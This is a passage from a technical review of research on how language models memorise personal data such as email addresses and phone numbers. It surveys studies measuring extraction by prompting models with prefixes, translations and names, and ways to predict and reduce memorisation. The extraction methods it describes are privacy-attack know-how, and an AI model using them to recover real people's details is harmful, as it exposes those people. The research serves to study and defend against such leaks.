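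Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent relation between the number of copies of a detail and its recovery when copies were few. Each fictional person appeared in about 2.7 medical conversations on average, and no detail had 10 or more copies. Recovery rates for the Enron email addresses also barely changed up to about five copies. Counting co-occurrences is therefore unlikely to show which of two private individuals is at greater risk if each one's details appear only a few times.

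A model that can't produce a person's identifier from their name may be able to after further training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, trained models on pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, then on unrelated text until they recovered fewer of the addresses. Further fine-tuning, in which the researchers supplied no real addresses, raised recovery by 6 to 21 percentage points across six models. In one comparison, recovery rose from 42% to 63%, while a matching model that had never trained on the pairs showed no gain. The effect was much weaker when the identifiers were randomly related to the names, as phone numbers are, so phone numbers may be harder to recover this way than email addresses.

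### Translated and reworded passages

An attacker may also know roughly what a web page said but not its exact words. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested this with web pages from the Pile. They translated the 200 tokens before each identifier into French, Italian, Spanish and German and used the translations as prompts. These prompts contain far more than a name, so the test falls between completing a passage and looking someone up by name. The table shows how many of 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers three of the models recovered.

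| Model | Emails, English original | Emails, French translation | Phones, English original | Phones, French translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 726 | 121 | 495 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 329 | 195 | 388 | 111 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 328 | 210 | 285 | 54 |

GPT-J trained mostly on English, and translating the prompts removed most of its recoveries. Llama and Qwen trained on many languages, and French prompts recovered about 60% as many email addresses as English ones. But a faithful translation keeps people's names, and the study did not control for addresses that a model could work out from them. Phone numbers are better evidence because a model can't work them out from a name. Llama still produced 111 of them, so it does not always need the exact tokens that came before a number.

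Rewording reduced extraction more than translation did in the multilingual models. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the passages in English, keeping the topic and general meaning, the models recovered only a quarter to a third as many email addresses as with the original wording. With paraphrases in another language, they recovered about a tenth as many. The developers of Llama and Qwen don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check how often these names and identifiers occurred together in it, or in how many different wordings.

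## Recall from training versus reconstruction from context

A model can print someone's correct email address without having memorised it. Suppose Dana Whitlock's address is dana.whitlock@northgatefreight.example, and the prompt is the invented signature from earlier sections up to the word "Email". The prompt contains Whitlock's name and employer, and many companies build their addresses from these parts. A model that had never trained on the address could therefore write it correctly at the first attempt, but it could not work out the phone number, 555-0142, from the name and employer.

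A model can reveal an address by recalling it from training or by guessing it from context. Deleting every copy of the address from the training text would prevent recall but not guessing. Guesses also distort the search for predictors of extraction risk, because the number of copies in the training text can't explain why a model recovers a string it didn't need to memorise.

### Training with and without the string

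The most direct test is to train the model again without the string. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a score for any training document x:

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

Suppose models trained on a page with Whitlock's details get the email address right 60% of the time and the phone number 30% of the time. Models trained without the page get the address right 55% of the time and never get the number right. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference between these rates, so it is 0.05 for the address and 0.30 for the number, even though models trained on the page get the address right twice as often.

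Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, and reused them to test every document. On average, 100 of the models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. Training a separate pair of models for each document would have been slow, and random differences between training runs would have obscured the result. A document's score was the difference between the two groups in the share of its tokens they predicted correctly. They did this for three text collections. One news report printed in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about share options scored 0.04, because its publisher had reused the same text for many companies and the models could learn it from the other versions.

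Counterfactual memorisation can understate how well a model has memorised a repeated string. If the same phone number appears on 200 pages, leaving out one page changes almost nothing, so every page scores close to zero even if the model has memorised the number perfectly. Among news articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39, but this doesn't mean that repetition protects anyone. To apply the test to a personal string, an experimenter has to remove all its copies. The *Hubble* experiments came close to this by planting some invented biographies and keeping similar ones out of the training data.

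Retraining a large commercial model hundreds of times to test for memorisation is impractical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a check that needs only the finished model. It divides the probability of a target after its own prefix by the target's average probability after random prefixes from the training data. "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by", but if it is also likely after many unrelated prefixes, the model may not have memorised that sentence.

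The logarithm of this ratio is the PMI of the prefix and the target, calculated from the model's probabilities instead of corpus counts. For 50 Wikipedia passages, it had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria would label as memorised were common enough to fail the new criterion. PMI is therefore more useful in this form than as a corpus statistic, but this form requires a trained model, so it can't predict anything before training.

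Comparison with random prefixes also can't distinguish recall from a guess based on a name. Random prefixes almost never contain "Dana Whitlock", so the address is unlikely after them and likely after its own prefix, whether the model recalls it or guesses it from the name. The mismatched prefixes in *Leak It* have the same limitation. That control lowered the email rate for Pythia 6.9B from 26.7% to 21.3%, but the lower rate can still include addresses guessed from names.

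### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models could complete verbatim into three categories. Each passage had a 32-token prefix and a 32-token target.

| Category | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies in the training data | Software licences, liturgy, web page boilerplate |
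| Reconstruction | A repeating or counting pattern | Chapter indexes, numbered lines of code |
| Recollection | Neither of these | Legal and religious passages with slight variations |

Recitation accounted for most memorised passages at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. Prashanth and colleagues consider recollection the most relevant category for privacy, because someone's details can cause harm even if the model trained on them only a few times.

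The rule for reconstruction is too narrow for personal strings because it covers only sequences that repeat or increment. Whitlock's address follows an obvious pattern but does neither, so a model's correct guess would be classified as recitation or recollection, depending on how many copies of the address were in the training data.

Prashanth and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each category to find which features predict memorisation. Among passages with few copies, each further copy made memorisation more likely, while rare tokens made it less likely. The result for rare tokens is evidence against PMI as a predictor, since PMI tends to be higher for strings made of rare parts. Among passages with six or more copies, additional copies had hardly any effect. This appears to contradict the Enron results, where the recovery rate for email addresses rose most steeply beyond 13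 copies. One possible reason is that the statistical model also included how well the language model predicted each passage. Repetition improves those predictions, so this feature may have absorbed much of the effect of extra copies.

### How much of the answer the prompt contains

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* offers a direct way to control for guesses. It scores how much of the target string the prompt already contains:

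cue = length of the longest substring shared by prompt and target ÷ length of the target

The researchers first convert both to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers, they keep only the digits. For email addresses, they score the username and the domain separately, ignore endings such as ".com", and average the two scores in proportion to length. Applied to Whitlock's details, the formula gives:

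| Target | Prompt | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Whitlock's work address | name: Dana Whitlock, email: | 0.46 |
| Whitlock's work address | The signature, including the employer | 1.00 |
| The same username at Gmail | name: Dana Whitlock, email: | 0.94 |
| 555-0142 | Text that includes the fax number 555-0143 | 0.86 |

In the first row, the prompt contains the whole username but almost nothing of the domain. The Gmail address scores much higher because its domain is short and shares four letters with the word "email".

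The researchers took nearly 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number, in 32 languages, from mC4, a public multilingual web collection. They prompted three models trained on mC4 with the 100 tokens before each identifier and used greedy decoding.

| Model and identifier | Recovered | Average cue when recovered | Average cue when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13 billion parameters: email | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
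| mGPT3, 13 billion: phone | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion: email | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 1.3 billion: phone | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560 million: email | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2, 560 million: phone | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

When the researchers kept only the cases with a cue below 0.5, recovery fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by only a digit or two. Half of the 118 phone numbers that the largest model recovered were French, which the researchers attribute to many near-duplicate numbers in the French text.

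The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 examples whose email addresses were absent from the training data. At every cue threshold, the models recovered these unseen addresses about as often as addresses they had trained on. This comparison resembles a counterfactual test and suggests that training on an address made little difference to whether these models could produce it.

Prompts that gave only a name, or a name and one other identifier, recovered 0.06% of email addresses and less than 0.01% of phone numbers from the largest model. Of the 172 correct email addresses, 143 were at Gmail, usually with the person's name as the username. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each prompt included an email address that contained the phone number's digits.

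The researchers also asked the models to list personal email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. In 20,000 replies per language for each type, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, less than 0.3% of what it generated. Many outputs were generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service". None of the real strings matched those recovered with the other prompts.

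### Why recovery is higher on other data

These results show that correct output is weak evidence of memorisation when the prompt contains most of the answer, but not that models rarely memorise personal strings. The three models have at most 13 billion parameters and divide their capacity among 61 or more languages. The researchers selected strings by format and language rather than by number of copies, so many may have occurred only once or twice in the training data. They also tested the models only by prompting them, not with attacks that use a model's internal states.

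Excluding strings with strong cues can remove memorised strings as well as guesses. If a fax number shares the first six of a phone number's seven digits, a model that guesses the last digit at random will be right one time in ten. A model that gets it right every time has probably memorised something, but the case would still be excluded because its cue is 0.86 (six of seven digits). The results for unseen email addresses largely resolve this problem for email addresses in the multilingual models, but not for other identifiers or models.

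A few recovered strings had weak cues. The only English phone number the largest model recovered had a cue of 0.20, and the only Swedish one had a cue of 0.33. These are better candidates for real memorisation than the hundreds of high-cue cases, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

In an earlier experiment, Pythia 6.9B reproduced 19.6% of email addresses, about 18 times the highest rate here. But that experiment didn't control for cues, and some of the addresses must have been easy to guess. Cues are a less convincing explanation for the 14.2% of IP addresses the model reproduced, because an IP address can't be worked out from a person's name, although the prompt may have contained a similar one.

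Training did make a difference on the Enron emails. With Huang, Shao and Chang's name-based header, GPT-Neo's recovery rate was more than six times as high for addresses in its training text as for others. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, GPT-J recovered 333 Enron email addresses when given their true prefixes. Their average cue score was 0.77, compared with 0.55 for the rest. Cues clearly helped there too, but some of the recovered addresses may have had much weaker cues than the average. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, GPT-J also produced hundreds of real addresses from a blank email header that contained no names, though it may have guessed some of them.

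A benchmark can also contain cues to the answer. Li and colleagues found that further training could revive forgotten email addresses, but they derived each person's name from the address, so that alice.smith became "Alice Smith" and every prompt contained the username. This helps explain why recovery rates were high, and why the effect was much weaker for identifiers randomly related to the names.

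### Secrets a model can copy and secrets it must predict

Cues also affect what a model learns during training. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and replies, training them to predict only the replies. In one task, the input was a rough draft of an email, and the reply was a polished version that always ended with the sender's name and a four-digit code. The researchers varied whether the draft also contained the code.

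After training, they hid the code in the input and measured its exposure, which is about 1 by chance and at most 13.29 for a four-digit code. They repeated the experiment with banking queries, questions about financial tables, and screenshots. The screenshot task used longer codes and 20,000 candidates, so its maximum was 14.29. These are the median results:

| Task and model | Code visible in the training input | Code hidden in the training input |
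|---|---|---|
| Banking queries, GPT-OSS-20B | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 |
| Financial questions, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 | 13.29 after 32 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 | 14.29 after 4 |

After being trained 512 times to write each code, the financial model still ranked it no higher than chance. The model had learned to copy the code from the input. When the researchers put a different code there, the banking and financial models wrote the new code every time, and the screenshot model did so in 91.2% of cases. Once a model can copy reliably, it already predicts the code well, so further examples probably do little to make it associate the code with the sender.

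The result also holds when the code is visible only in encoded form. In some email experiments, the input gave the code as a binary number or a sequence of fruit names, which the model had to decode. When codes appeared 16 or more times, median exposure for encoded codes was lower than for hidden codes but higher than for visible ones. After 64 appearances, greedy decoding recovered every hidden code in every model tested, but none of the visible or encoded ones.

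In the screenshot experiments, too, the model memorised more when the code was harder to work out from the input. The researchers altered the displayed code by reversing blocks of characters, shifting each character along the alphabet, or both. After four appearances, exposure was between 1.2 and 1.9 with reversal alone, 3.05 with the largest shift alone, and as high as 8.76 with the two combined.

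A name-based email address resembles one of these encoded secrets with a very easy code. If the text before it contains the name and employer, a model can learn the general pattern instead of the particular address. A model can't derive a randomly assigned phone number this way. However, the experiments used fine-tuning and invented codes, whereas during pretraining, the initial training on large text collections, a model has to predict every token, including the first mention of a phone number in a document. The researchers note that a model that had not yet learned to copy might memorise even visible secrets.

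### Position in training and other people's secrets

In the same experiments, the researchers found large differences between codes that appeared the same number of times. In the banking task, they placed all eight appearances of each hidden code in one fifth of the training run. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the model.

| Position of the eight appearances | Median exposure, constant learning rate | Median exposure, falling learning rate |
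|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, later codes left a stronger trace because the model had less time to forget them. When the rate fell towards zero, the last examples barely changed the model. *Hubble* also found that late copies were more likely to be memorised, but these results show that a falling learning rate can reverse the order. Appearing late in training is therefore not a reliable sign of high risk unless the learning rate is known.

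Exposure also depended on spacing. In the screenshot task, two appearances 125 training steps apart led to higher exposure than two that were 16 steps apart, even when the second appearance came at about the same point in training.

One person's risk can also depend on how often other people's secrets appear. In the screenshot task, codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.11. Adding other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times raised this to 6.99, although the original codes and their positions stayed the same. In the banking task, the exposure of codes that appeared four times rose from 3.36 to the maximum when other codes appeared more often.

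These comparisons also increased the total number of examples with codes, so another experiment kept that number fixed. It used two sets of 64 codes, with each code appearing eight times. Moving the second set from after the first to before it raised exposure for 86% of the codes in the first set, with a median increase of 4.77 bits. Practice with similar records may make later ones easier to memorise, though the experiments don't identify the mechanism. In a single run, 512 different codes shown once each didn't have this effect, so familiarity with the format may not be enough.

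A staff directory in the training text could therefore raise the extraction risk for someone who appears elsewhere in a similar format. Counting copies of that person's phone number would not reveal the added risk.

### Personal data that appears only in the input

Hospitals and banks often fine-tune models on records that contain names, even though the desired output doesn't. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. One of its datasets consists of 26,306 private German discharge letters. The output is the follow-up plan, with all personal data removed. If memorisation depends on having to predict a string, this training should add little memorisation of the personal data in the input.

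The results for Llama 3.2 1B mostly support that expectation. The table compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Each cell gives the total number of names recovered, followed by the number of distinct names.

| Test on the discharge letters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The right name, given the 50 tokens before it | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| The right name, given its first letter as well | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
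| Any name in the letters, with an instruction to recover lost training text | 45,637 (17,282) | 46,186 (17,725) |

Szep and colleagues cite the large numbers in the last row as evidence that the plain prefix test underestimates memorisation. But the model produced almost as many matches before training on these private letters, so nearly all the matches must be names it could write anyway. In the second row, fine-tuning made the model repeat some names more often without increasing the number of distinct names.

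Other models gave mixed results. With the plain prefix, the number of distinct names produced that occur in the letters rose from 1,528 before fine-tuning to 4,626 afterwards for Qwen3-1.7B, but fell from 1,002 to 310 for Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning also made Llama 3.2 1B assign higher probabilities to the correct names. That comparison used the same names before and after training, so the increase could reflect either memorising them or learning how German discharge letters are written. Memorisation from inputs remains possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than it appears from the raw counts.

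The number of times a name occurred in the letters was a poor predictor of how often the model produced it, explaining less than 24% of the variation. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when Szep and colleagues used a learning rate about ten times higher. They suggest that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency. The header names also fit the pattern in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, because the model processed them often but never had to write them.

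### Counting the predictions made without help

The number of times a model had to predict a string with no earlier copy in its context is probably a better guide to memorisation than the number of times the string occurred. If Whitlock's signature appears five times in each of 12 email threads, the phone number in it occurs 60 times. But a model that trains on each thread as one text has to predict the number unaided only 12 times, because it can copy the later occurrences from the first one in the thread.

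Cues such as a name and an employer reduce how much of an email address the model needs to memorise during training, but they also make the address easier to produce in an extraction test. Email addresses can therefore have higher recovery rates than phone numbers even if the model has memorised less about each one. This would help explain the gap between the two in most of the prefix tests.

A developer could estimate how often a model had to predict a string unaided by discounting copies that appear after the same string, or most of it, in the same document. The experiments support this only indirectly, because the clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning on invented codes. A test on pretraining data would need phone numbers that appear equally often, some repeated within a few documents and others spread across many.

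## Compressibility, partial copies and ease of learning as predictors

As well as counting copies, a developer can measure how the base model responds to each passage before fine-tuning on it. These measurements rank memorised passages above others far better than chance in emails, code and web text. However, most of the evidence concerns 50-token passages, and only one set of experiments deals with personal strings by themselves.

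### Compressed size, perplexity and a trial training step

The simplest measurement is compressed size, which requires only the text. The compression program zlib replaces repeated text with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a page of repeated disclaimers shrinks far more than a page of ordinary prose.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a passage. In an earlier example, a model gave the four tokens of Whitlock's phone number probabilities of 0.8, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.3. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these, or about 1.47, as if the model were choosing between about one and a half equally likely tokens at each step. Its logarithm, about 0.39 here, is the loss, which training reduces. Loss variance measures how much the loss differs from token to token. The last token of the phone number accounts for nearly 80% of the total loss.

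Other measurements estimate how readily the model could learn the passage. The gradient norm measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the model's parameters. To find the one-step loss change, an experimenter trains the model on the passage for one small step, records how far the loss falls, and restores the original model. If the loss on the phone number fell from 0.39 to 0.36, the absolute change would be 0.03 and the relative change about 8%.

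A classifier combines such measurements into one risk score and ranks the passages by it. The usual measure of ranking quality is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen memorised passage ranks above a randomly chosen passage that the model did not memorise. For example, if a classifier ranks five passages and the model memorised the first and third, there are six ways to pair a memorised passage with a non-memorised one. The memorised passage ranks higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

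### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, tested these measurements on six text collections. They fine-tuned three models (Pythia 1.4B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B) separately on a million sequences from each collection. A sequence counted as memorised if it passed the standard 50-token prefix test. They left out sequences the base model could already complete. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates from the classifier's data because repetition would otherwise explain much of the result.

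The classifier learned from the outcome of one fine-tuning run. These are its AUC scores for Pythia, on sequences held back from the classifier's training:

| Collection | Share memorised | Compressed size | Perplexity and loss variance | Gradient norm and one-step loss change | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| WildChat (chatbot conversations) | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
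| The Stack (code) | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| OpenWebMath (mathematics) | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| PG-19 (books) | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Compressed size was a weak predictor everywhere. Measurements that use the model were much better predictors, and on the Enron emails, perplexity and loss variance predicted almost as well as the full set of measurements.

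Pythia's Enron score is probably inflated, because Pythia had already trained on these emails as part of the Pile. It may have nearly memorised some of them before fine-tuning, even though the base model could not complete them exactly. With all the measurements, the classifier scored 0.892 for Qwen and 0.850 for Llama on the same collection. A single training step reduced Pythia's relative loss 7.1 times as much on memorised emails as on others, compared with 1.7 times for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama. This is consistent with Pythia relearning some of the emails.

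Even an AUC close to 1 allows many false alarms when memorisation is rare. To imitate an audit, Borkar and colleagues ranked one million new sequences from each collection except Enron, which had no unused emails left. For Pythia on FineWeb, the top 1% of the ranking contained 94.6% of the memorised sequences, but only about 90 of the 10,000 sequences in that 1% were memorised. On WildChat, the top 1% contained just 7.2% of the memorised sequences, no better than a ranking by perplexity alone. The full classifier was most useful for mathematics, where it raised the share of memorised sequences found in the top 1% from 39.1% to 73.5%.

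### Removing the highest-ranked passages

A developer can use the ranking to delete the riskiest passages before training. Borkar and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 1.5B and compared the result with deleting passages at random. The table shows the share of sequences that the model memorised.

| Collection | Nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
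| WildChat | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 2.90% |
| The Stack | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 1.87% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| PG-19 | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% |
| FineWeb | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the top 10% roughly halved memorisation in code and nearly eliminated it in mathematics, books and web pages. Performance changed little, with perplexity on new text from the same collection rising by at most 1.6% and accuracy on five standard benchmarks changing by no more than 1.7 percentage points.

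The experiment left out the Enron emails, so it doesn't show how much this would protect the people in them. Most of the memorisation remained in WildChat, which is the closest of the five to everyday correspondence. The classifier is also meant to find passages whose 50-token continuation the model will reproduce exactly. A passage could rank low because its wording is hard to predict, yet still contain a phone number that the model learns.

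### Transfer between models and the effect of size

A classifier trained on one model family also worked on others, with an average AUC of 0.924 compared with 0.964 within a family. It transferred similarly well between text collections, except to WildChat. A company could therefore train the classifier once and reuse it, as long as the company recalculated the perplexity and gradient measurements with the model it planned to fine-tune.

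A list of risky passages compiled for one model family could not be reused for another. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models on the same web pages and found no overlap between the families in what they memorised. Compressibility scores correlated at 0.95 or more between families, but passages with low perplexity for one family had high perplexity for the others. Tokenisers may account for part of this, since the first 50 tokens of a passage can end at a different word in each family. No statistic calculated from the text alone, including any association measure, could predict these differences between families.

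Within a family, the lists do overlap. When Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the largest memorised 93% to 95% of what the smallest did, and much more besides. The share memorised followed a power law:

share memorised ∝ Nᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was 0.39 for WildChat, 0.43 for The Stack and 0.83 for FineWeb, so a model ten times larger memorised about 2.5 to 6.8 times as much, depending on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues had found that in pretrained models, a tenfold increase in size added a fixed number of percentage points instead. The power law fitted the fine-tuned models better, but it was fitted to five model sizes, and the exponent for The Stack could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.72.

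Inspecting a fixed number of sequences also catches a smaller share of the memorised ones as models memorise more. For code, the top 1% of the ranking contained 29.5% of the sequences the smallest model memorised but 8.8% of those the largest model memorised, because the largest model memorised far more sequences than would fit in the top 1%.

### Short and long overlaps in the Enron emails

Removing whole duplicates still leaves partial copies, such as a disclaimer that ends many different messages. To measure these, Borkar and colleagues took each 50-token continuation, listed the 43 strings of eight consecutive tokens in it, and added up how often each occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. They compared memorised sequences with others that had a similar starting loss and, in most cases, a similar one-step loss change, so that ease of learning could not explain the difference.

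In the other five collections, the sequences that Pythia memorised had more eight-token overlap. For code with a moderate one-step loss change, the medians were about 13,000 for memorised sequences and 298 for the rest. On the Enron emails, the direction was mostly the reverse:

| Enron emails, by how Pythia learned them | Median overlap, memorised | Median overlap, not memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss from the start | 19,400 | 17,400 |
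| Higher loss, fast drop | 3,200 | 5,100 |
| Higher loss, moderate drop | 7,200 | 14,200 |
| Higher loss, slow drop | 10,000 | 17,800 |

When Borkar and colleagues counted strings of 32 tokens instead of eight, memorised emails had more overlap than the rest in all four groups. Among emails with a fast drop, the median was 426 for memorised emails and 109 for the others. Borkar's team suggests that headers, disclaimers and forwarded text repeat the same short strings across so many Enron emails that eight-token overlap doesn't distinguish memorised emails from the rest.

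Association measures can mislead as predictors of extraction because they usually cover only two or three words. A phrase such as "the intended recipient" would get a high score from frequency or G² in office email, but it occurs in many disclaimers that continue differently. Even if a model has learned the phrase perfectly, the phrase alone doesn't determine which continuation a tester is looking for. After 32 tokens of repeated text, few continuations are possible.

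The warning applies mainly to text full of templates, and not to every model trained on it. Qwen showed the reversal only for emails with a low starting loss, and Llama didn't show it at all. Pythia's earlier training on these emails may have contributed to the reversal, because it could have learned the most common templates well enough for Borkar and colleagues to exclude them as already memorised.

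Longer strings have a different drawback for personal data. A phone number may be only four tokens long, so a repeated 32-token string that contains it must also include the surrounding signature or sentence. Counting repeated 32-token strings would detect Whitlock's number in 60 copies of the same signature, but not in 60 sentences by different colleagues. Yet *Hubble* showed with paraphrased biographies that a large enough model can memorise details that recur in varied wording.

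Text that resembled Pythia's earlier training data, the Pile, was easier to learn. Among all the Enron sequences, memorised or not, the median eight-token overlap with the Pile was 75,700 for those with a low starting loss, 1,300 for those whose loss dropped fast and 467 for those whose loss dropped slowly. Longer repetition within the fine-tuning data was a better guide to what the model then memorised.

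### Overlap with other people's email addresses

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, directly tested the effect of partial copies on personal strings. They inserted Enron email addresses into encyclopaedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on this text. At regular intervals, they prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of unrelated web text and checked whether it printed any of the addresses. The prompts weren't chosen to contain the owners' names, so this test gives the model less help than the usual prefix test.

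The model did not output some addresses at the first check after training on them, but did output them after further training on other text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation. It accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they observed, and late in training it was more common than immediate memorisation.

Text that shared names with an address seems to have triggered most of these cases. For 177 such addresses, Borkar and colleagues deleted any intervening text that contained the names in the address and repeated that part of the training. All but 10 stopped appearing. In a smaller test with four addresses, they replaced the intervening text with other text chosen at random, and the addresses still became extractable in 35.7% of trials. Deleting the names therefore had a larger effect than changing the training text alone would suggest, although the two tests used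 different addresses.

They then asked why a model printed one address and not another with the same first name. They used a classifier to compare 192 assisted addresses with 886 that the model had not memorised. Its inputs were the number of two-, three- and four-token strings that an address shared with earlier and with later training text, and the frequencies of the surname and the email domain. Overlap of two-token strings with later text had the largest weight, 7.0, followed by domain frequency at 1.7. Overlap with earlier text had negative weights. These weights are hard to interpret individually, because an address that shares a three-token string with another text also shares the two-token strings inside it.

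Two-token strings were useful here, even though eight-token strings had been misleading for whole emails. This is probably because two tokens can be a large part of an email address but only a small part of a 50-token passage. If the model trains on dana.whitlock@northgatefreight.example and later on many messages from a Dana Whitcombe at the same company, most of the pieces of Whitlock's address recur without the address itself, and a count of exact copies would not include them.

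The classifier found 87.4% of the assisted addresses, and 93.7% of the addresses it flagged were correct. One address in four in the test set was memorised, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the others. If only one address in a hundred were memorised and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

### How one person's data affects another's risk

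The same experiments show that a person's risk can change when a developer adds or removes other people's data. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the second on those and another 10%, and so on. With top-k sampling, the model trained on all the addresses printed 283 of them, compared with 57 for the model trained on half. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the model trained on more addresses also printed more of the addresses in the smaller set. For the first 10%, the increase was about 7.5-fold. *Unmasking the Secret Code* found a similar effect with invented codes.

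Removing some addresses from the training data can also expose others. Borkar and colleagues deleted every address that the model had printed, fine-tuned the base model again, and repeated the same prompts with greedy decoding. The new model printed addresses that the first one had not. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion and retraining. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, and both kinds of deletion exposed more than retraining on the unchanged data did.

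The newly exposed addresses had low perplexity in the original model, much like those it had already output, so they were probably nearly extractable from the start. A developer could use perplexity to predict who is likely to be exposed next. Without that check, deleting one person's data at their request may shift the risk to someone who made no request.

Deletion can still help. In the distillation experiments, Borkar and colleagues removed all 706 passages that a model had memorised and trained it again. The retrained model memorised only four passages, all of them new. They knew which passages to remove because they had already trained the model once, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to what deletion based on a forecast could achieve.

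### Near-duplicates and repetitive text

Partial copies can also be nearly complete. In their work on fine-tuning, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith treated two sequences as near-duplicates if at least 80% of the distinct five-token strings found in either sequence occurred in both. Two forms that differ only in a phone number, the private part of the form, easily pass this test. A 128-token sequence has 124 five-token strings, and changing a four-token phone number in the middle alters eight of them. If every string is distinct, the two forms share 116 of 132 strings, or 88%.

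Counting near-duplicates still helps find risky passages. When the researchers kept the duplicates and gave the classifier their counts, the counts and compressed size scored 0.88 on the Enron emails for all three models, without perplexity or gradient measurements. On WildChat they scored about 0.95, compared with 0.79 or less for perplexity and loss variance. Almost all the sequences the models didn't memorise were unique. For email and conversations, a developer can therefore get much of the benefit of the full classifier by counting exact and approximate copies.

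Compressed size alone was a weak predictor in the fine-tuning experiments but the strongest in those on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger one's output probabilities. The distilled model memorised less than half as much as the same model did after ordinary fine-tuning. Of the 706 passages it memorised, 95.7% were also memorised by both the larger model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one, and these were highly compressible. Compressibility may therefore identify the passages that are easiest to memorise better than the borderline ones. The fine-tuning experiments also excluded passages that the base model could already complete, which probably removed some of the most repetitive text.

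Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Frequency*. They report that about 79% of the sequences Pythia models memorised had "low redundancy", meaning little predictable repetition. But the score in their published formula rises with entropy, or the variety of tokens, so a low score should mean that the text is repetitive.

The formula can only give values between 1 and 2, but the reported averages for memorised sequences run from 4.15 in the smallest model to 4.45 in the largest. Those averages fit plain entropy in bits. A 32-token prefix has an entropy of 5 bits if every token is different, and 4 bits if 16 different tokens each appear twice. If the scores are entropies, the models mostly memorised the more repetitive text, which agrees with the other results, and larger models also memorised more varied text.

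A model can also find a string easy to learn because it has learned general patterns, rather than because it has memorised that particular string. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on artificial languages with known grammars, which let them control how often each string occurred. By the usual test, which counts a string as memorised once its loss falls below a fixed threshold, Mistral-7B memorised the most frequent of three strings after 6 passes over the data and the other two after 10 and 12.

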